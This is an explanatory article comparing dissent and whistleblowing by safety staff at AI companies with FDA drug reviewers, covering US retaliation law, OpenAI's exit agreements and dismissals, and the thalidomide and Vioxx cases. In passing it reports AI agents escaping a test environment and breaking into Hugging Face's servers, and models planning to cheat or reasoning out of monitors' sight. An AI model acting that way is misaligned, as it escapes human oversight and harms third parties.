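# Whistleblowing and dissent by safety staff in AI companies and fee-funded regulators

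## What are whistleblowing and dissent, and why compare AI companies with regulators?

Some organisations employ experts to judge whether a product is safe, and those experts sometimes object to their managers' plans. Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company tests a new model in the weeks before its release. She concludes that it gives too much help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon, and that the company should hold it back. Her managers read the same results, find the safeguards adequate and keep the release date. Suppose also that a medical reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, studies the trial data for a new drug. He concludes that the benefit is too uncertain to justify the liver damage some patients suffered, and recommends refusal. His director weighs the same data and approves the drug.

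Neither of them has blown the whistle so far. Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Dissent is broader and doesn't require an accusation. The FDA director may have followed every rule, and may turn out to be right about the drug. The distinction matters because US law mostly protects people who report certain kinds of information to certain recipients. An expert who only thinks a decision is mistaken can fall outside that protection.

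### From disagreement to disclosure

Professional disagreement is part of the job, as when the researcher writes a negative assessment and argues for it in the release meeting, or the reviewer puts his recommendation in the file. Some organisations also run a dissent channel, a procedure through which staff can record or appeal such a disagreement without alleging wrongdoing. These channels may protect staff less than they appear to. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles retaliation complaints from federal employees, considers it "untested" whether whistleblower statutes cover the use of a dissent channel, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on safeguards for a single large project to build advanced AI.

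Internal reporting means telling a manager, a compliance office or the board that the organisation is breaking a rule or creating a danger. This is already whistleblowing, because the complaint is about the organisation's conduct. Reporting to an authority means taking the same complaint to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the legal institute LawAI, treats the core case as an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the government.

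Public disclosure, to a journalist or on social media, usually carries more legal risk. LawAI explains that the Defend Trade Secrets Act shields employees from liability for revealing a trade secret only if they do so in confidence, to an official or a lawyer, and solely to report a suspected violation of law, so disclosure to a newspaper does not qualify. Employees who resign in protest, with or without a public letter, give up the job that most of these laws would have protected. In a narrow exception, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates many retaliation complaints, treats a resignation as a dismissal if the employer responded to a protected report by deliberately making work so unpleasant that a reasonable person would have felt compelled to leave.

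Scholars distinguish whistleblowing from dissent in different ways. Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational dissidence*, treated whistleblowing as a kind of dissent. They modelled it as a series of decisions by members of an organisation who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing, followed by the reactions of those in charge. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, separated whistleblowing from protest, and protest inside an organisation from protest in public. People can move between these categories. In one of De Maria's cases, Susan Ray reported inside a Canadian hospital that a fellow nurse was treating psychologically disturbed patients inappropriately. When that achieved nothing, she went to the profession's regulator, and her colleagues turned on her.

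Well-known whistleblowers often follow that path. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020. Half made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outside party. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly; the ranges allow for cases with missing information. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower got the message out. It leaves out problems that a manager fixed soon after an employee raised them, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary internal report ends badly.

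### The four parts of a retaliation claim

A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Retaliation is a dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm that an employer inflicts because of a protected disclosure. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements common to the 25 federal statutes the agency enforces.

A **protected disclosure** is a report whose content is of a kind the statute covers and which goes to a recipient the statute recognises. According to OSHA's manual for investigators, the employee generally needs only a reasonable belief that there was a violation or hazard, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. Federal law uses the broader term "protected activity", which can also include testifying or refusing dangerous work.

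A retaliation claim requires that someone who took or influenced the decision against the employee knew, or at least suspected, that the employee made the report. Investigators can infer this. If a complaint concerns a plant's only lathe, and the plant has one lathe operator, the employer can work out who complained. The same reasoning would apply to a safety team in which three people ran the test at issue. The requirement is also met if the executive who made the decision knew nothing about the report but acted on the advice of a supervisor who did know and wanted revenge.

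An **adverse action** is anything that could discourage a reasonable employee from reporting. Dismissal and demotion are the obvious examples, but threats, a transfer to less interesting work, or criticizing the employee to a future employer can also count.

**Causation** requires that the disclosure contributed to the harm. Employers seldom record that they punished someone for a disclosure, so investigators look at circumstances, such as a short gap between report and punishment, hostile remarks by managers, lighter treatment of colleagues who did the same thing, or an official explanation that keeps changing.

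### The contributing-factor test

Statutes differ in how strong the causal link between the disclosure and the employer's action must be. Under the most demanding standard, the but-for test, the employee must show that the employer would not have acted without the disclosure. The contributing-factor test is much easier to meet, because the employee only has to show that the disclosure played some part in the decision.

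The employer can then defend itself by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. Under contributing-factor statutes, it must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", which OSHA explains as highly probable or reasonably certain. The employee has to prove her part only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. California adopted both standards of proof in SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

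The choice of test can decide a case. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG, a manufacturer, in the stores of a large retailer. By his account, his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered, so that PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained to the company's ethics hotline. He was also missing his sales targets, and PPG dismissed him some months later. A federal trial court applied an older test from discrimination law, which requires the employee to show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext for the real one. Lawson's sales results really were poor, and he lost. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, Justice Kruger (2022), writing for the California Supreme Court, held that this was the wrong test for whistleblowers under the state's general labour law. An employer can have both a genuine, lawful reason and a retaliatory one,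 and the employee meets her burden if the retaliatory reason contributed to the dismissal.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI researcher works in California for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models. She assesses catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. She has reasonable cause to believe that the new model poses such a danger, and she tells the state's Attorney General. In the same month, she breaks her employer's confidentiality rule by sending an unpublished test report to a friend at another company for a second opinion on the statistics. Three weeks later her employer dismisses her, citing only the breach.

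In an email, her director complains about the letter to the Attorney General and then recommends dismissing her. Personnel files show that five other employees had broken the same rule in similar ways, and that the company dismissed three and warned two. Suppose the court concludes from this evidence that there is a 60% chance she would have lost her job anyway. Courts do not really work with such numbers, but the figure shows how the tests differ.

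| Test | What the researcher must prove | What the company must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | She would probably have kept her job without the disclosure | Nothing | Company wins |
| Pretext | The breach was a cover for the real reason | Nothing, but it must offer evidence of a lawful reason | Company wins |
| Motivating factor, used in federal environmental statutes | The disclosure was a substantial factor | It would probably have dismissed her anyway | Company wins |
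| Contributing factor, used in SB 53 | The disclosure played some part | It is highly probable that it would have dismissed her anyway | Researcher wins |

The facts are the same in every row. At 60%, the company can show that it would probably have dismissed the employee anyway, but not that this was highly probable. It loses for that reason only under the contributing-factor test.

The result depends on how the company treated the five earlier offenders. If it had dismissed all five, it would have a strong defence even under SB 53, because a protected report does not shield an employee from discipline for unrelated misconduct. OSHA's *Unprotected activities distinguished*, a federal rule on workplace-safety complaints, contains the same principle. If the company had only warned all five, the researcher would have a good case under any of the tests. A company that enforces its confidentiality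 rules only occasionally therefore weakens its own defence.

It also matters where she sent the test report. If she had sent it only to the Attorney General, as part of her disclosure, the company could hardly have cited the breach as an independent reason, because SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to enforce a rule or contract that prevents such a disclosure. That part of the law would not have helped her if she had sent the report to a newspaper, because it covers only disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company.

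Federal courts still disagree about how large a part a complaint must have played in a dismissal. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his reports to clients reflected his own views. He told a supervisor that two people on the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategy, and UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint. A jury awarded him $903,300. In February 2024 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee in Murray's position must prove that the complaint contributed to the dismissal but does not have to prove that the employer acted out of hostility, as Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) records.

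Murray still lost the verdict. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three appeal judges ruled that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor too loosely, as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. They held that the complaint must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The report affects how the dismissal comes about but isn't a reason for it. In his petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), Murray counted eight other circuits that use the looser definition. The court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so the disagreement remains. The director's email in the invented case would probably satisfy either definition,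 but a claim supported only by suspicious timing could fail under the stricter one.

### Where the comparison with regulators holds, and where it fails

AI safety researchers and drug reviewers are both specialists whose judgement outsiders cannot easily replace. SB 53's special protections apply specifically to the first group, employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Both groups also work with information the public cannot see. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry and recommended whistleblower protection as one remedy. Katyal (2026), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2019, similarly argued that when companies keep their systems secret, employees may be the only people able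 to tell anyone what is wrong with them.

AI companies and fee-funded regulators also both face pressure to approve products, though for different reasons. An AI company earns money from releasing its model. A drug regulator sells nothing, but it may collect user fees, which companies pay to the agency that reviews their products. The FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), which Congress renews every five years, and in return the agency commits to review deadlines. A company pays for a review whether or not its drug is approved, but the worry is that an agency that relies on the industry's money and agrees to deadlines with it will become reluctant to reject drugs.

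The comparison fails on legal power. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, and its duty is to the public. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer (annual revenue above $500 million) writes its own safety framework, sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses its own model. It must publish a summary of the results by the day it deploys the model, and it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, but no state official has to approve the release. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed an approval system for frontier AI modeled on the FDA's, which would give the drug reviewer a true counterpart. For now, the AI researcher more closely resembles a safety scientist employed by the drug company.

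That difference affects what an objection can achieve. When a director overrules an FDA reviewer, a public authority has still examined the drug, and the reviewer can cite the legal standard for approval. When an AI company overrules its researcher, there may be no second review by anyone, and the company largely wrote the standard itself. Federal employees also have their own whistleblower statute, whereas private employees have no general federal protection and depend on state law or on statutes for particular industries, as LawAI explains.

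Evidence about user fees therefore needs to be applied to AI with care. A finding that fees influence drug reviewers would not show that AI companies pressure their own researchers, whose employer has a far more direct stake in what they find. It would be more relevant to third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models, where the developer pays for the test.

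## What has happened to AI company staff who objected?

Most of the public cases come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The first big dispute there, in spring 2024, was over what staff could say after leaving.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. People who left received a separation agreement that included a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. In May 2024 the news site Vox published documents showing that departing employees who did not sign within 60 days could lose equity that had already vested. Those who did sign could not disclose that the agreement existed.

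Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He expected to give up about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. He later told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and was not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

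After the Vox report, OpenAI said it did not intend to take vested equity from people who refused to sign. This did not satisfy its critics. The company soon dropped both the non-disparagement clause and the equity provision and conceded that they were inappropriate, according to VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024).

Who knew about the agreements is still disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first denied knowing about them, but documents bearing his signature later surfaced, though the signature does not prove that he had read the clause. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* describes a court filing by twelve former employees in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In an affidavit accompanying the filing, Todor Markov, a former researcher, wrote that the episode had led him to believe Altman had lied to employees.

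Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever cancelled a former employee's equity. The threat could still have silenced people, and there is no way to count those who signed and then kept quiet. A complaint that anonymous whistleblowers had filed against OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, became public in July 2024. Whistleblowers Blog reports that five senators then asked Altman about agreements that might have stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators.

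### Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a precedent at Google

Also in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the "Superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control future AI systems more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that he was an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had joined a failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. So office politics is a third possible explanation, besides leaking and retaliation.

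Aschenbrenner gave his account in an interview, which the newsletter thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that spies, especially Chinese ones, could steal the company's trained models and research secrets, and he shared it with the board after a serious security incident. The human resources department called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, and officially warned him for sending the memo. When OpenAI later dismissed him, he says, he heard that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The main official reason was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier.

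An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. If his account is accurate, he reported a danger to his own board, and his employer then told him that the report was the deciding factor. That is far better evidence than most claimants get. But no court has tested his account, and neither side has published the warning or the planning document.

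In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, left the company after a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She replied with conditions for staying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree a leaving date. Google answered that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication. Two months later Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

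### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it covers illegal conduct and no law yet addressed many of the dangers that worried them. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

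1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
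4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first point. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), a spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let employees decide when the other routes had failed.

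Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for calling the company reckless but offering few details. The criticism is fair if the letter is meant as evidence, though people who believe confidentiality agreements bind them can hardly give details. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

### An executive's dismissal and two resignations in 2026

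In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT write erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". Neither the evidence for the allegation nor any document linking her dismissal to adult mode is public. In the week the story broke, an OpenAI researcher resigned because she thought the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT could lead to manipulation of users.

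The resignations that drew the most attention came in the autumn, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jacob Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs most of its data, first at OpenAI and then at its main rival, Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, writing on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were "gambling with our lives".

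Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what it would do as the pressure grew, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left after four months, before any of his equity vested, so he could not have been talking up the value of his own shares. Nobody has reported that Anthropic punished him. The company had recently said that it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

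David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the end of September, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In a resignation essay that thezvi quotes, Robinson wrote that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted new scientific methods for checking how models behave when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable models.

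Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly called the core of Robinson's critique of the company's lack of outside safety expertise "substantial and correct". Achiam wrote that practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Robinson did not allege that OpenAI had retaliated against him.

### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety teams, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

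Since late 2024, many models have written out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read this text and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat or to break into something. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability to monitor models. Wang and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down might be more powerful, but it would be harder to check.

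In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing work on designs of that kind. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research non-profit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

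Greenblatt was also connected to OpenAI through METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR examine records of what the agents had done. METR hired Greenblatt to help, and OpenAI made Korbak its technical contact. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that METR and Redwood had six days for the inquiry in the end. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

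METR published its report in late August. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it stronger but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak.

Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

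The three say that they received no written explanation of what information they had mishandled, and that managers gave each of them a different reason.

| Researcher | Role | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI's technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were at fault |
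| Mikita Balesni | Worked across companies on keeping model reasoning visible, and on the Hugging Face investigation | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details first and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

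### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied being the source for The Information or going beyond their remit with outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as writing that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep letting its researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. They were particularly worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR.

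OpenAI agreed on policy but refused to discuss the evidence. In an internal memo sent the day before the letter appeared, a research leader "strongly" endorsed the three recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claim that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and not only in dealings with the outside evaluators. In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI referred to a "breach of trust". It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

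Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The letter puts political pressure on OpenAI but does not oblige it to answer.

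As far as public reports show, none of the three had sued OpenAI, filed a formal complaint or reached a settlement by early December 2026. California sued the company on 16 November over a different matter. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that a culture of putting growth before safety made the Hugging Face attack predictable. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The case could make internal documents public, and some of them might concern how the company treated staff who objected.

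OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR, on the day California sued. So it did not use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, although thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September.

### Was the stated reason a pretext?

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the reasons were probably pretextual, because they were weak, differed from person to person and were given in simultaneous meetings. Wang's case gives his view some support. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing the executive's inbox, but a company spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to what Wang did with the access, but it has not explained this.

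The simultaneous meetings are weaker evidence. A company that decides to dismiss three people after a leak investigation has an ordinary reason to do it all at once, before they can warn one another or copy files. It would also likely give different reasons for the dismissals if its investigators had found a different breach in each case.

OpenAI also had good reason to protect the design of its models, which is among its most valuable secrets, and a news site had just published a story about it. Even Anthropic, which agreed in October to give METR staff access much like its own employees', told its employees not to discuss model architectures with them. OpenAI also knew Balesni and Korbak's views when it hired them, because they had already led the paper on visible reasoning. That makes it less likely that they lost their jobs over their opinions alone. But managers may still have minded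 when the two argued against a design the company wanted because of those opinions, or pushed for outsiders to see more.

OpenAI cited the disappearing messages as a reason for the dismissals, according to Balesni and Korbak, though the company says that the use of Signal, which it had not approved, was not the only reason. Korbak calls automatic deletion a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Because the messages are gone, OpenAI may be unable to prove that they contained any secrets, and the researchers can't easily prove that they were harmless. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and nobody has publicly identified its source.

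The most useful missing evidence is how OpenAI treated the other employees its investigators questioned, and only OpenAI has those records. The claim of retaliation would be much stronger if some of those employees had also messaged outsiders on Signal but had not argued with management and kept their jobs.

Even if the stated reason for the dismissals proved to be a pretext, the three might not have a legal claim. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, pointed out soon after the dismissals that California's protections do not cover disclosures to private outsiders. He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were fair until more facts were known.

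### Staff who criticised their employers and stayed

Many people have said alarming things about their own employer's work without losing their jobs. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on the need to be able to slow AI development. Signing it was safe, since the signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's Pachocki, according to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

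Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making models reliably do what people intend. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control and was not on course to have one. Anthropic is not known to have disciplined him. Achiam's endorsement of Robinson's critique is a similar case at OpenAI, and participants in the website frominside.ai have also criticised their employers publicly and kept their jobs.

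Hubinger and Achiam are senior, and both were agreeing with criticism that someone else had already published. Neither appears to have revealed anything confidential. Aschenbrenner, Balesni and Korbak had all been in contact with outside researchers about their work, and OpenAI said it dismissed them over their handling of information. The public record fits two explanations. Companies may tolerate opinions but enforce confidentiality. Confidentiality may also be the easiest rule to use against safety researchers, because their work often requires them to talk to people outside the company.

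Managers can also reject an objection. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate of retaliation

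Counting these cases would tell us very little about how often AI companies punish people who object, because cases in which a manager listened hardly ever make the news. Beri and Baker's sample of famous whistleblowers has the same flaw.

Suppose 500 employees raise a serious safety objection in one year and their employers dismiss five of them for it, a rate of 1%. If the press covers all five dismissals, three resignations and two people who spoke out and stayed, someone working from press reports would find five dismissals among ten cases, a rate of 50%.

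Other errors make the count too low. An employee who gets duller projects or a poor performance review after objecting will rarely make the news, and former OpenAI staff who signed the old exit agreement had a strong financial reason to stay silent. There is also no agreed way to classify the public cases. The dismissals of Aschenbrenner, the three researchers and the executive who opposed adult mode were retaliation according to the employees and ordinary discipline according to OpenAI. Employers seldom publish the evidence that would settle such disputes, partly to protect the privacy of those involved and partly because anything they publish could be used against them in court.

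The effect on colleagues is just as hard to measure. Korbak says people still at OpenAI have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm it on the record. A reliable estimate would need a list of all the objections raised inside a company, including those managers accepted, and what happened to each objector's job over the next year or two. No frontier developer is known to publish such a list.

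## What has happened to regulators' reviewers who objected to approvals?

Disputes inside regulators leave a better public record than those inside AI companies. The FDA publishes many of its internal review memos after approving a drug, and Congress and inspectors general can obtain emails and interview managers. In several cases, we know what the scientists disagreed about, who settled the question and what happened to those who objected.

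### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician, joined the FDA in 1960 as one of its few medical officers. One of her first assignments was an application to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already available in dozens of countries. The law required the manufacturer to provide evidence that the drug was safe, and Kelsey found it inadequate. According to the FDA's short biography *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, the company pressed her constantly and kept sending what it regarded as proof, but she kept refusing approval. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which had affected thousands of babies.

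Thalidomide did not go on sale in the United States in those years, and in 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey the highest award open to a federal civil servant. She later ran the FDA branch for experimental drugs and then, until the 1990s, the division that checks the integrity of clinical trials.

Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because the company did not have the evidence she asked for, and the FDA let her refusal stand. She had not predicted the birth defects the drug caused. The company pressured her three decades before user fees, so companies can pressure a regulator's staff without funding the regulator. Her case is unusually easy to judge because other countries allowed the drug, and the birth defects there showed what she had prevented.

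### David Graham and Vioxx

David Graham was associate director for science and medicine in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, which watched for harm from medicines already on sale. His dispute with the agency was about Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck. The FDA approved it in May 1999, partly because it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs.

Officials later disagreed about whether there had been early signs of heart trouble. Sandra Kweder, speaking for the FDA office that had approved the drug, told a Senate committee that pre-approval data on about 5,000 patients had shown no increase in heart attacks (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, 2004). David Graham told the same hearing that one pre-approval study had found a nearly sevenfold increase, even at a low dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

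In 2000 a Merck trial of some 8,000 patients found that those on high-dose Vioxx had five times the risk of heart attack of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck said this was because naproxen protects the heart. The trial could not test this explanation because it had no placebo group, which would have left people with rheumatoid arthritis in pain. The FDA added the result to the drug's label in 2002.

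Graham thought the agency should have banned the high dose. To measure the risk, he and Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care provider, studied 1.39 million patients' records. Of these patients, 26,748 had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with patients on Celebrex, a rival drug, those on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and those on the low dose had 1.5 times.

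In August 2004 he asked for clearance to present these results at a conference in France. His conclusion was that nobody should prescribe or take the high dose. By his account, managers pressed him to change it and threatened to keep him from presenting. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an email that he change the conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning.

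Kweder described the same exchange as scientific review. Colleagues had questioned the study's design and statistics, and had noted that the label already advised against long-term use of the high dose. Graham then "chose to revise his conclusions voluntarily", she said, and gave his presentation with a disclaimer. But FDA rules required him to get his managers' clearance, so it is hard to call the change fully voluntary, even if some of the criticisms were sound.

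Graham testified that on 22 September an FDA manager called his study "a scientific rumor". Eight days later Merck chose to withdraw Vioxx, after a trial showed more heart attacks and strokes in patients taking the drug than in those taking a placebo, from the eighteenth month onwards.

The number of people the drug harmed is much less certain. Graham's team estimated from the Kaiser data that there were nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He told the senators that the true number was more likely 88,000 to 139,000, based on the higher risks in two Merck trials, and that 30% to 40% of these people had probably died. That would mean roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. The higher estimate assumes that ordinary patients faced the same added risk as trial volunteers. The lower one comes from comparing Vioxx with Celebrex, so it leaves out any harm the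 two drugs share.

Graham blamed the agency's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to restrict it later, while his own office could only advise. He also complained that managers wanted statistically conclusive proof of harm, which often required studies too large to carry out. Under that rule, a drug stays on sale while the evidence is unclear.

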